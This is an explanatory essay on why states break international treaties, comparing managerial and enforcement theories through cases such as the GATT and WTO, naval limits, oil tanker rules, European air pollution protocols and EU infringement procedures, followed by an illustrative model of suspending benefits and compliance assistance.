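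Under the GATT, a government that believed another had broken the rules could ask for a panel to investigate. The members then had to adopt the panel's report by consensus, so the losing country could block it. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) describes panels that wrote weak reports to avoid being blocked. It cites an earlier count in which only two fifths of the rulings for a complainant led to full compliance, while nearly a third led to none. From 1974 to 1994, the United States unilaterally imposed retaliation, or publicly threatened it, in half the cases it brought to the GATT.

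The WTO reversed the rule on consensus, so that panel reports took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. It also set deadlines for panels. If a losing country neither dropped the offending measure nor offered compensation, the complainant automatically received permission to retaliate. The GATT had used sanctions only once. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper rules without this protection against cheating, and Downs says the record of the negotiations supports this.

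The timing fits the theory, but other factors also influenced the negotiations. Bearce and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, attribute the conclusion of the talks to the raw power of the United States and the European Community. A government that accepts strong enforcement can also disable it later. Appointing judges to the WTO's appeals body still requires consensus, and the body needs three judges to hear a case. The United States blocked appointments under both Obama and Trump, and by December 2019 only one judge was left.

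The GATT lasted for nearly fifty years with weak penalties, and Downs thinks governments made them weak on purpose. Political leaders usually wanted free trade, but they knew that in a bad recession they might need to protect an industry, and they could not predict when. So they set the penalty high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they could still cheat occasionally. On this view, the weakness of the GATT's penalties is evidence that governments expected penalties to deter cheating.

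### Fifty environmental agreements

For a later article, Downs and two colleagues read fifty environmental treaties that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration. Five promised something vague, such as "appropriate action". The other ten named a sanction or a procedure for imposing one, or relied on fines or domestic enforcement.

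They scored each treaty for enforcement and depth. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Treaties with stronger enforcement were usually also deeper.

However, this study measured depth by how much states' behaviour had changed since they signed, not by how much the treaty required. That measure includes changes with other causes, such as the fall in pollution when the former Soviet economies collapsed. It also makes it hard to tell whether strong enforcement produced the large changes, or whether governments that cared strongly about a problem were willing both to cut pollution and to accept penalties. The finding still counts against the view that enforcement clauses are merely symbolic, since they are associated with large changes in behaviour.

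Downs accepts that governments might be wrong to believe that penalties work. The best test would compare many deep treaties that differed only in enforcement, but states usually attach penalties to deep treaties, so there are few without them to compare. He points instead to isolated cases where depth and enforcement did not match. One is the GATT, and another is a series of ambitious fishing agreements that had little enforcement and that members often broke. Limited capacity explains some of the violations, because monitoring catches is expensive. But Downs and colleagues report that many of the worst offenders were rich states that could have paid for the monitoring. These states saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen when other countries would not restrain theirs.

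### Whether governments choose their excuses

The evidence from trade and fishing suggests that some breaches are deliberate. Downs also questions the causes that managerial theorists give for the rest. If negotiators chose vague wording to hide a disagreement, asking them to clarify it later will probably reopen that disagreement. A government can also use ambiguity to excuse something it had already decided to do.

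He makes a similar point about capacity. A poor country may truly lack inspectors, but governments also decide how many to hire and how closely to supervise them. Officials may do less than they could because it is easier or more profitable. Politicians tend to put more resources into oversight after a scandal, once voters start to care.

A government may have chosen the limits on its own capacity, which complicates the definition of a wilful breach. A ministry with two inspectors cannot enforce a law on a thousand factories, but the government may have chosen to give it only two. Downs worries that assistance in such cases will create moral hazard, in which protection from the consequences of a failure makes people less careful to avoid it. If breaking a treaty brings in money, the violator and other members may decide that compliance is less urgent than they thought. He offers no data on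 how often this happens, and he grants that limits on capacity are often real. He concludes that treaty bodies should handle assistance with care, not that they should withhold it.

### The cost of punishing

Managerial theorists doubt that states will punish each other even when, in theory, they should. One reason is that punishment also hurts the country imposing it, which gets 1 instead of 3 in the table of payoffs while both countries have high tariffs. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist whom Downs and colleagues quote, notes that a single violation may not be worth a response. Members that retaliate by breaking the treaty themselves also hurt states that have complied, and may not hurt the violator enough to matter.

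Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions succeed mostly against states that are economically vulnerable or politically weak. Retaliation may also provoke further retaliation, or alienate a state whose support the retaliating government will need later.

The WTO's automatic permission to retaliate does not remove this inequality, since a small country buys too little from a large one to do it much harm. Pollution treaties are hard to enforce because other states cannot stop a violator from enjoying the cleaner air that their own cuts produce. Downs suggests linking these treaties to something states can withhold, such as trade, but acknowledges that each state has less incentive to punish violators as membership grows.

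He has a stronger answer to the argument that penalties are unimportant because states rarely use them. A threat that works does not have to be carried out, so sanctions would be rare whether enforcement were effective or irrelevant. Similarly, states may settle a dispute by negotiation because they agree, or because one of them fears the consequences of a formal ruling, much as a defendant accepts a plea bargain to avoid a trial.

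Downs and colleagues think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more to drive international cooperation than dispute settlement and penalties combined, especially in trade. They accept that such changes could make a deep treaty easy to keep by reducing the incentive to cheat. They still emphasise penalties because governments know much more about how to write them into a treaty than about how to change what other governments want.

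### Fewer members and stricter rules

Near the end of their article, Downs and colleagues suggest that if some states will often be tempted to cheat, the others could leave them out. A smaller group could agree on stricter rules and enforce them, and the extra depth might be worth more than the missing members. Downs and colleagues do not claim to know whether states face this choice between depth and membership. They developed the idea further in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), in which a treaty starts with a few committed states and admits others later.

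Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning behind such a trade-off with an example of eleven states, ordered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven choose a common limit by majority vote, they get the limit the sixth state prefers. If only the first five join, they get the stricter limit the third state prefers.

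Downs's article has some evidence that starting small works. Of the fifty environmental treaties he studied, fourteen had invited nearly everyone, asked for little at first and avoided coercion. Another seven had begun with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The median treaty among the seven was 53 per cent deeper on his rough scale than the median among the fourteen, and the difference remained after he allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the fourteen seemed to have achieved nothing. Membership of the seven had also grown, by an average of 308 per cent. This small sample suggests that strong enforcement need not keep new members away.

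Gilligan argues that the trade-off arises only when every member has to adopt the same policy. Many treaties don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for instance, set different emissions limits for its members. A treaty of this kind can set a smaller cut for a reluctant state without relaxing anyone else's duties.

In one of his examples, four states would each choose to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would choose 2, for a total of 6 without a treaty. A treaty among all five lowers the total to about 2.2, even though the fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third. If the four exclude it, the total is about 3.5, because the fifth state still emits 2 units and the four cut less when they get nothing from it in return. The excluded state is better off, since it benefits from the others' cuts without making any itself.

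Gilligan's model includes punishment for cheating, so he does not assume that everyone will comply. But he does assume that a treaty fails unless every invited state accepts it, so no state can refuse to join and still benefit. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, which matters because real treaties usually enter into force without every invited state.

The evidence from existing treaties is mixed. According to Bearce and colleagues, the few studies that compared treaties at their founding found little sign of a trade-off. Their own study followed the GATT and the WTO over time and found that each increased trade between its members most when membership was smallest. The effect weakened as more countries joined, until it was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to consensus decision-making, which gave every new member a veto over new rules and, under the GATT, over panel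 reports. If they are right, the members of a large treaty might avoid much of the problem by changing how they make decisions. However, much else about world trade changed as membership grew, so the effect of membership is difficult to isolate.

Whether starting small works also depends on which states stay out. The treaty banning landmines could do a lot of good without the United States, Russia or China, because many of the countries that joined had mines in their soil. Downs contrasts it with an imagined agreement among developing countries to ban research on missile defence, which would achieve very little.

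## What studies of treaty breaches have found

Breaches should be most common where rules are vague or governments are weak if managerial theorists are right, and where governments must give up a lot to comply and penalties are light if enforcement theorists are right. Researchers have looked for these patterns in the history of particular treaties and in data on thousands of breaches.

### Warships above the limit

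The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Downs and colleagues cite it as evidence against the managerial school because arms control scholars considered it the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons. Japan's *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. A shipyard can misjudge a ship's weight, but 20 per cent is a large error, and a government that had made an honest mistake could have announced the true figure. Incapacity does not excuse the breaches either, because a navy needs no foreign help to build a smaller ship.

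The American breach is less clear. The treaty let the United States convert two unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, and the finished ships, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, were closer to 36,000. But American officials applied another clause to the carriers, which allowed 3,000 extra tons on existing large warships for protection against air and submarine attack. The excess matches that allowance, so this looks more like a convenient reading of the text than a secret violation.

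Downs and colleagues also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced and carried 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch ones. However, Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936, and it did not begin building the *Yamato* until 1937. The false figures show that Japan was willing to deceive other navies, but building the ship did not breach the treaty.

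Some of the rules were vague. Japan had promised not to fortify the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, but the treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification". Downs and colleagues accept this but argue that vague rules about fortifying islands do not excuse Japan's cruiser violations. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about. The treaty members never brought the violations under control, so the case provides evidence about why states cheat but little about what would have stopped them.

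### Discharge limits and equipment rules for oil tankers

After unloading, an oil tanker needs seawater as ballast to stay stable. Tankers used to carry this water in their empty cargo tanks, where it mixed with leftover oil, and crews pumped the mixture into the sea. An international treaty limited these discharges from 1954, but until 1978 they were three to thirty times the legal limit. That year, governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo, but almost every shipowner installed them when required.

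In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell compared the two rules. Owners had strong financial reasons to break both, and both applied to the same countries over the same years, so he attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules. This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the field because national wealth, administrative skill and attitudes to the sea were the same for both rules.

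Part of the difference was that violations of the equipment rule were easier to detect. An inspector in port can check whether a ship has the right tanks and a certificate to prove it, but hardly anyone sees discharges at night in mid-ocean. The equipment rule also left fewer opportunities to cheat, because an owner decided about the tanks once, with a shipyard involved, while a crew could break the discharge limit on every voyage. In a second article (1994), Mitchell describes the rules as having "coerced compliance by preventing most violations".

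The other part was the penalty, since ports could turn away or detain a tanker that had no certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine for an illegal discharge. Downs and colleagues therefore count the case as a success for enforcement, although managerial theorists had counted it as a success for management. Detention would have been useless if inspectors could not tell which ships to detain, and inspection without consequences would have given owners little reason to pay for the tanks. Because the equipment rule introduced easy inspection and a costly penalty at the same time, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

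*Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how leadership on oil pollution passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the environment and had much more power over other countries. American pressure may explain why governments adopted the equipment rule, but it does less to explain why owners obeyed that rule and kept breaking the discharge limit while both were in force.

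Shipowners decided whether to comply, so the case is better evidence of how governments can control companies than of why governments break their own promises.

### Air pollution limits in Europe

The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 is a useful test of the managerial account because researchers can check each of the account's explanations for breaches separately. The protocol set national limits on four air pollutants, mostly for European countries, to be met by 2010. Every party met its limit for sulphur, but several missed theirs for nitrogen oxides, which come from burning fuel in vehicles, power stations and industry. Germany's emissions of nitrogen oxides in 2010 were 23 per cent above its limit. Ambiguity does not explain these failures, because each limit is a number and the parties never disagreed about what the text meant. The parties also had more than a decade to prepare, and unexpected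 developments after 1999 explain only a small part of such failures.

Studies usually measure a state's capacity by national income per head and by the World Bank's ratings of how well each government works, which draw on surveys of experts, citizens and companies. States that ranked higher on either measure did not comply better with the Gothenburg limits.

In a larger set of 176 national limits from five European air pollution protocols, states that scored higher on the World Bank's scale tended to do worse against their limits. A score one point higher, roughly the gap between Portugal and Finland, is associated with a result about 11 percentage points worse, after allowing for the size of the cut required. States also tended to comply less when the required cut was larger, as enforcement theorists would predict.

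Norway's case may show how state capacity could make compliance worse. A capable government that puts oil ahead of clean air will probably use its capacity to produce more oil. Norway missed its 2010 limit for nitrogen oxides although experts had warned the government early and often. A 1999 estimate put the cost of compliance at only 200 to 300 million kroner a year, and the technology existed. Officials proposed a tax on the emissions several times, but policy remained weak until 2007. Meanwhile, other ministries were effectively helping the oil and gas industry to expand. In a 2020 interview, Harald Rensvik, the environment ministry's top civil servant from 1996 to 2011, said that economic interests with support at the highest political level had repeatedly blocked efforts to cut emissions. He is not a neutral witness, because his ministry lost those arguments, but the long record of warnings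 and rejected proposals supports his account.

These results count against the managerial account for this group of countries. They do not show that capacity is unimportant in general, because few of the countries are poor by world standards. The measures are also crude, since income per head reflects how much people drive and consume as well as what their government can do. Because the protocols had no strong penalties, the data cannot show whether penalties would have worked on Norway.

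### Screening and constraining

The selection problem also affects statistics on a treaty's members, because states choose which treaties to join as well as whether to comply. The best-known dispute about this concerns Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the IMF's approval, and not to run several exchange rates at once. Members may postpone acceptance for years, so researchers can compare governments that have made the promise with those that have not.

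The political scientist Beth Simmons made this comparison in 2000 and found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments, even after she allowed for economic conditions. She argued that breaking a public legal promise would damage a government's reputation and alarm investors and other governments, so the promise itself discouraged restrictions.

Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments tended to accept Article VIII once they were already able to comply with it, so part of the difference Simmons had found would have existed without acceptance. Von Stein used a statistical model that estimated the decision to accept along with later conduct, and the apparent effect of acceptance became much smaller. She concluded that Article VIII had screened states more than it had constrained them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded the same year by matching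 governments that had accepted with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect.

In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, Simmons (2010) explains that burdens before joining, such as the effort of getting a treaty through a legislature, screen out governments that do not intend to comply, while the consequences of a breach can constrain governments that have joined. Both effects produce a high rate of compliance among members, and she calls the methods for separating them "highly imperfect". Matching can account only for differences that researchers have measured, and von Stein's method requires assumptions about unmeasured differences.

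Simmons also reports survey experiments by Michael Tomz, in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy when Tomz told them that it violated international law. This suggests that a treaty can make policies that breach it less popular at home, although Simmons warns that survey opinions do not translate easily into pressure at elections.

### How cases end in the European Union

The European Union (EU) has much more data on breaches than other treaty systems. Selection is also less of a problem, because a member cannot pick which EU laws apply to it and may be outvoted when the others adopt one. Most of the cases concern directives, EU laws that each member must turn into national law by a deadline, normally within two years.

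Tallberg's *Paths to Compliance* (2002) followed these cases through the EU's infringement procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts by discussing a suspected breach informally with the government. If that fails, it sends a letter of formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" setting out its legal case, and then refers the matter to the European Court of Justice. A government that ignores the court's judgment faces the same steps again, and this time the court can impose a daily fine.

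Most cases end long before that. The table shows where the 1,900 cases that the Commission closed in 1999 had got to.

| Where the case ended | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before a formal notice | 763 | 40.2% |
| After a formal notice, before a reasoned opinion | 593 | 31.2% |
| After a reasoned opinion, before referral to the court | 435 | 22.9% |
| After referral, before a judgment | 40 | 2.1% |
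| After a judgment, before a second formal notice | 46 | 2.4% |
| During the second procedure, for ignoring a judgment | 23 | 1.2% |

The pattern is similar over a longer period. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to the twelve countries that were members by 1986. It issued a reasoned opinion in 38 per cent of these cases and referred 11 per cent to the court. Only 3 per cent of Denmark's cases reached the court, compared with 20 per cent of Italy's.

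Tallberg credits this to a "management-enforcement ladder". At the bottom, the EU pays for some of the adjustment, gives new members extra time, and publishes guidance where a rule is unclear. Informal talks resolve cases that arose from misunderstanding. Higher up, the Commission publicises violations and threatens to go to court, where it wins about 90 per cent of its cases. Governments settle partly because the rule is clearer and partly because the next step would be worse for them.

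His strongest evidence that clarification needs to be backed by a threat comes from before 1993, when the court could not impose fines. It could tell a government exactly what the law required, but governments failed to comply with a growing number of judgments, some for many years. The Commission began to propose fines in 1997, and by 2000 it had done so in 21 cases, for amounts from 6,000 to 264,000 euros a day. Governments usually complied quickly, and only Greece had to pay, over waste dumping in Crete. France settled one case fifteen years after the original complaint and eleven years after the judgment. However, the Commission also became more aggressive in other ways during the 1990s, so fines may not be the only reason governments complied.

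The size of a penalty matters as well. In the WTO, a losing government can keep the illegal measure and accept retaliation of about equal value. The EU did this to keep its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. By April 2000, governments had refused to comply with four of the WTO's thirty-two final rulings. They evidently valued some of these measures more than the trade they lost.

Tallberg finds a similar combination outside Europe. He cites a comparison of eight areas of environmental regulation in which Raustiala and David Victor concluded that enforcement tools had worked when governments used them, "especially when the sanction has been to withdraw assistance". Most of the cases never got beyond discussion and negotiation, so the conclusion rests on a few disputes, notably the ozone treaty's dealings with Russia.

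The EU's results may not carry over to ordinary treaties. Its members have given an independent body the power to bring cases against them. Governments seldom bring cases against each other, for fear of retaliation. Citizens and companies can also sue their own government in national courts for breaking EU law. The procedure can still be slow, and a breach listed as a success in the table may have lasted for years.

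### Power, capacity and politics

Tallberg also asked what caused the breaches, and found support for both schools. EU rules on air pollution, for example, followed the German approach, so Germany had little to change. The same rules conflicted with Spain's existing ones, and the Spanish authorities refused to put them into effect because of the cost. Staffing gaps explain the breaches less well. In the 1980s they caused compliance problems in Britain and Ireland but seldom in France, yet France had a worse record of infringements than the other two.

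Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, tested the explanations together on more than 6,300 violations. They found that powerful members broke EU law most often and that small countries with efficient bureaucracies had the best records. The effect of power fits the enforcement account, because a large country can more easily resist pressure, while the effect of bureaucracy fits the managerial account. But two other measures of capacity, national income per head and a government's freedom from domestic opponents who could block it, had no effect.

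Börzel, Hofmann and Panke (2012) found in *Caving in or Sitting it Out?* that power and capacity also help explain why some governments hold out through the later stages of the procedure while others give in. In *Policy Matters But How?* (2011), they showed that the rule itself also affects how often governments break it and how long they persist, so the same government may be unable to carry out one directive and unwilling to carry out another.

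Börzel (2021), in *Why Noncompliance*, added politicisation, the extent to which an EU rule becomes a matter of public argument at home. It can affect governments both when they negotiate a rule and when they apply it. This helps explain why some of the countries most critical of the EU, such as Denmark and Britain while it was a member, have had better compliance records than enthusiastic ones such as Italy. A government with sceptical voters has good reason to fight a costly rule before adoption, and may have less to resist afterwards. Börzel also finds no growing problem of noncompliance, even though the EU has taken on more members and more law.

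Her account of ordinary disputes gives the managerial school some support. Governments usually argue that a law does not cover the case at hand, or that the Commission has misunderstood what it requires. They seldom deny that the law binds them, though Hungary and Poland did so over the organisation of their political institutions. The support is limited because, as Downs points out, governments can use ambiguity as an excuse.

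All this work depends on the Commission's records. Börzel coded individual cases by hand from its annual reports and found that they did not add up to the reports' own totals. Officials attributed the mismatch to their reporting methods, then offered her cases from their own database on condition that she not use her hand-coded data. The official data are probably better, but they still contain only breaches that the Commission noticed and chose to pursue. A failure to apply a law in practice is harder to spot than a failure to pass it on time.

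### Accidental and intentional breaches

The drop in cases from one stage to the next can also mislead. A case may end early because the government complied or because the Commission gave up. Fjelstul and Carrubba (2018), in *The Politics of International Oversight*, built a mathematical model of the choices facing each side and tested it on more than 13,000 infringement cases from 2003 to 2013. They conclude that governments break EU law both by accident and on purpose, and that intentional breaches are more common. The Commission corrects many of these but drops cases it thinks it will probably lose. Some early endings that look like successful management must therefore be cases the Commission dropped because it expected to lose.

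This is the most direct statistical challenge to the managerial claim that few breaches are wilful. However, Fjelstul and Carrubba inferred governments' intentions from how cases proceeded, so their conclusion depends on the accuracy of their model of how governments and the Commission behave. Their study also concerns the EU, whose rules are deeper than those of most treaties, so deliberate breaches may be more common there than elsewhere.

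### Inferring motives from conduct

Researchers disagree about what counts as inability to comply. Tallberg attributes a breach to incapacity only if the central government could not have secured compliance on its own, for instance because a region controls the relevant law. He counts a government that gives in to a lobby as unwilling, because it could have refused. Börzel and colleagues treat a government's freedom from domestic opponents with a veto as a form of capacity. If a coalition partner blocks a pollution law to protect the car industry, Tallberg would probably call the breach a choice, whereas Börzel and colleagues' definition would make it a sign of limited capacity. Some of the disagreement about how often states breach treaties deliberately comes from these differences in definition.

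Large datasets can show which kinds of states and rules are associated with more breaches. These patterns can cast doubt on sweeping claims, such as that wilful breaches are rare everywhere, but they cannot establish whether a particular breach was wilful, because an efficient government can still fail by accident and a weak one can still cheat.

A government's conduct after an obstacle is removed is often better evidence of whether it wanted to comply. Soon after Finland joined the EU in 1995, the Commission opened many proceedings against it, largely because the self-governing Åland Islands had to pass their own versions of many EU laws and were slow to do so. After Finland found a way of dealing with the islands, the number of proceedings fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Its government had evidently wanted to comply. Norway, by contrast, let the deadline pass even though it had the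 money, the technology and years of warning.

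## How losing a benefit affects the will and the capacity to comply

Suspending a benefit gives a government a reason to comply, but it can also make compliance harder. Enforcement theorists have written mostly about the first effect. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) respond to critics who say that international law is not really law because it has no police. They argue that a community can also enforce its rules by "outcasting" offenders, which means denying them the benefits of cooperation and membership without using force. This kind of enforcement depends entirely on giving offenders a reason to comply.

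In medieval Iceland, ordinary people enforced a sentence of outlawry, mainly by refusing to deal with the outlaw. Members of the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, carry each other's mail and can stop carrying the mail of a country that won't do the same. The legal scholar Wolfgang Friedmann made a similar point in a 1969 lecture, quoted in *Outcasting the Aggressor*, when he called the privilege of taking part in common activities the "essential sanction" of international law.

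### When exclusion hurts

Exclusion is a penalty only if the state values what it loses. When Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, Burma was so isolated that other countries had few benefits left to withdraw from it. Exclusion also tends to be a heavier penalty when the group is larger. The small, strict treaties that Downs and colleagues suggested therefore have a drawback, since a small group may have less to withhold.

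The other members must also be able to withhold the benefit from one state without losing it themselves. Human rights treaties have the same difficulty as pollution treaties, because states cannot sensibly respond to torture by torturing their own citizens. Both kinds of treaty must therefore be linked to a separate benefit. A state that seriously violates the European Convention on Human Rights can lose its place in the Council of Europe, and with it access to more than two hundred treaties.

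The International Atomic Energy Agency offers experts, equipment and training to states that accept its inspections of their nuclear sites. In June 1994 its board suspended technical assistance to North Korea, which announced a few days later that it was leaving the agency. Losing this help evidently mattered less to the government than whatever it hoped to gain by keeping inspectors out.

A penalty is also weak if the state can get the lost benefit elsewhere. Libya was suspected of involvement in bombing two airliners, one over Scotland and one over Niger. Hathaway and Shapiro think sanctions by only Britain, Chad and Niger would have put little pressure on it. In 1992 the UN Security Council instead required every member to restrict flights, arms sales and diplomatic contact. Libya eventually surrendered the suspects for trial.

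Withholding even a valuable benefit may harm the other members too much for them to do it. Antigua won a World Trade Organization case against American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but by 2011 it had not done so. The United States supplied 58 per cent of Antigua's imports and also provided for its security, so Antigua had far more to lose from a quarrel.

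Aid is different because suspending it saves the donor money. Mertens (2024), in *Carrots as Sticks*, argues that suspending aid works better than economic sanctions partly for this reason and partly because it directly affects the recipient government's budget. He cites earlier research in which economic coercion succeeded 38 per cent of the time. According to a Devpolicy article (2018), suspending aid also threatens a government's hold on power, because aid goes disproportionately to elites and other key supporters. The article adds that this advantage over other sanctions disappears after about two and a half years.

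Both arguments concern foreign aid in general. A grant to train customs officers probably does little for a president's supporters, so withdrawing it may put much less pressure on the government than these findings suggest. Donors also save money when they withdraw aid, which is a reason for caution. Hathaway and Shapiro warn that states may look for an excuse to exclude others when they benefit from doing so, as when an industry wants protection from imports. They recommend that a neutral body first confirm the breach and that the penalty be proportionate to the harm.

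In most of Hathaway and Shapiro's examples, the excluded state remains as able to comply as before. A country can resume carrying foreign mail whether or not other countries are carrying its own. Downs does not distinguish between imposing a penalty and withdrawing a benefit, because both make breach less attractive. But the distinction matters if the state was using the benefit to comply, because withdrawing it can also make the state less able to do so.

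### A model of threat and return

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a finding from the literature. It has four quantities:

- *G* is what a state saves by not complying, which is also what a sincere effort to comply would cost it.
- *q* is the chance that a sincere effort succeeds.
- *d* is the chance that the other members find out about a breach.
- *L* is the value to the state of the benefits at stake.

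Suppose the treaty body suspends benefits for every breach it finds, whatever the cause. A state that makes no effort saves *G* but can expect to lose *d* × *L*. A state that makes an effort can still fail, with a chance of 1 − *q*, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*) × *d* × *L*. Effort therefore reduces the expected penalty by *q* × *d* × *L*, and it pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *G*

If the treaty body punishes only wilful breaches, and can always recognise them, a state that tries has nothing to fear. Effort then pays when

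*d* × *L* > *G*

The calculation changes once the treaty body has suspended the benefits. The state has already lost them, and suppose it can get them back only by complying successfully. Detection no longer matters because the state has to demonstrate its compliance. Effort now pays when

*q* × *L* > *G*

Let *G* be 10, *d* 0.8, *L* 20 and *q* 0.9. If the treaty body punishes every breach, effort is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 14.4 to the state. This is more than the 10 the state gives up by making it, so the threat deters breaches.

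Now suppose that the benefits include compliance assistance, worth 4 of the 20, and that without it the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.4. After a full suspension, an attempt to return is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. The state would like its benefits back, but the burden of trying to earn them is greater than 8.

The treaty body could instead exempt the assistance and suspend only the other benefits, worth 16. This weakens the threat to 11.5, which is still enough to deter. After a suspension, the state keeps its 0.9 chance of success, so trying to return is worth 14.4.

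| | Assistance suspended too | Assistance exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits at stake (*L*) | 20 | 16 |
| Value of effort before a suspension (*q* × *d* × *L*) | 14.4 | 11.5 |
| Chance of success after a suspension (*q*) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Value of effort after a suspension (*q* × *L*) | 8 | 14.4 |

The right-hand column matters even if the threat of suspension deters cheating, because states that try to comply can still be suspended. A state that always tries still fails one time in ten, and the other members discover 80 per cent of those failures. If the choice comes up annually, the state has an 8 per cent chance of suspension each year and a 57 per cent chance of at least one suspension in ten years. A treaty body that punishes every breach will eventually suspend states that never cheated, and a full suspension leaves them with no reason to keep trying.

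### The enforcement school's reply

These results depend on *G*. If *G* rises to 13, the full threat of 14.4 still deters, but the threat that exempts assistance, at 11.5, does not. In that case, an enforcement theorist can fairly say that exempting assistance has protected the state's capacity to comply but weakened its will to do so. The table shows the results for other values of *G*.

| What the state saves by not complying (*G*) | Assistance suspended too | Assistance exempt |
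|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 | Threat deters, and a suspended state tries to return | Threat deters, and a suspended state tries to return |
| 8 to 11.5 | Threat deters, but a suspended state gives up | Threat deters, and a suspended state tries to return |
| 11.5 to 14.4 | Threat deters, but a suspended state gives up | Threat does not deter, but a suspended state tries to return |
| More than 14.4 | Threat does not deter, and a suspended state gives up | Threat does not deter, and a suspended state gives up |

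Exempting assistance is clearly better in the second row. In the third, the treaty body has to choose between a stronger threat and an easier return. The model probably understates the threat of full suspension, because a government that looks ahead will see that it might never get back in, as with the endless punishment in the tariff model.

Return is also less valuable in the third row than it looks. A state with a *G* of 13 would comply to get its benefits back, but would then face the same weak threat as before and could stop complying again. The other members could prevent this by improving inspection enough to raise the chance of detection from 0.8 to just over 0.9, which would bring the exempted threat above 13. They could also put another benefit worth 4 at stake, provided the state does not need it to comply. That would restore the full threat of 14.4 and make an attempt to return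 worth 18.

The model takes the assistance as given, although someone has to decide to pay for it. *Enforcement and capacity building in international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2010) models that decision. A rich donor gives aid to a poor state, which must carry out a policy in exchange. When the policy fails, the donor cannot be sure whether the poor state disobeyed or made an honest mistake.

Urpelainen finds that a donor's willingness to build a poor state's capacity depends on the penalty for an apparent failure to comply. If both sides suspend cooperation, both want the poor state to have more capacity. If the donor can demand compensation instead, it builds capacity only when cooperation would otherwise be impossible. This is probably because a suspension also hurts the donor, giving it an interest in preventing accidental failures, whereas compensation makes up for them. If so, the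 prospect of suspension can encourage assistance, and the two schools' remedies may support each other. A treaty with many members is more complicated, because the states that pay for assistance may not be the ones that a breach harms most.

### Feigned incapacity

Punishing only wilful breaches may protect honest states, but it also gives dishonest ones a reason to look incapable, especially if other members respond to incapacity with money. A government can leave posts empty, lose records or ask for further studies, and outsiders may find it hard to tell this from ordinary administrative weakness.

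To include this in the model, let *f* be the chance that a state which made no effort passes for one that tried and failed. Its expected penalty falls from *d* × *L* to *d* × (1 − *f*) × *L*. With the original numbers, that is 16 × (1 − *f*), which drops below 10 once *f* exceeds 0.375. So if incapacity is excused, the penalty stops deterring states from making no effort when more than three in eight of those that do so pass as having tried.

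Whether the treaty body should punish every breach depends on how capable the state is. For a state with a 0.9 chance of success, punishing every breach is the stronger deterrent once more than one pretender in ten escapes. For a state with only a 0.4 chance, punishing every breach makes effort worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = 6.4, which is too little to deter. A state that expects to fail and be punished anyway has little reason to try. The treaty body would therefore do better to improve its ability to recognise pretence than to be strict with weak states.

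### Assistance that rewards failure

The moral hazard that worried Downs can arise without pretence, since a government that truly lacks capacity may also put off fixing the problem if it expects others to pay. Joint Implementation, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, shows how strong this incentive can be. Companies earned sellable credits for projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions, and some chemical plants in Russia earned them by destroying HFC-23 and SF<sub>6</sub>, two powerful greenhouse gases that the plants produced as waste.

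The credits could be worth far more than it cost to destroy the gases. According to SEI's *Joint Implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds*, the operators of three plants removed safeguards in 2011 and increased production of the gases to unprecedented levels, which earned them more credits.

These were companies selling credits, not governments receiving assistance for a breach, but the general danger is the same when payment grows with the size of the problem. A treaty body can reduce this danger by paying for a fixed project, such as a laboratory or a training course, instead of for each ton of pollution removed. It can also give help that has little value to a government that doesn't intend to comply.

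Exempting assistance from suspension need not reward a breach. A state that keeps the training programme it already had gets no additional assistance by breaking the treaty. Increasing assistance after a breach is riskier, because the extra money adds to what the state gains by failing to comply. A treaty body that wants to increase assistance could ask the government to contribute some of its own money, so that failing to comply always costs it something.

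### Assistance that frees money for other uses

Aid is fungible when a government can use it to replace its own spending. If a government was going to hire twenty inspectors anyway, a foreign grant for their salaries lets it spend the same amount on something else. The grant adds no inspectors, so it works as a reward benefit.

The case for exempting assistance from suspension is weaker when the government can replace what it loses. If it can replace a suspended grant from its own budget, its chance of success need not fall from 0.9 to 0.4, and suspension mostly affects its will to comply. Skill is harder to replace than money, though. A country with no engineers who can dismantle a chemical weapon may be unable to hire any quickly, even if it has the money.

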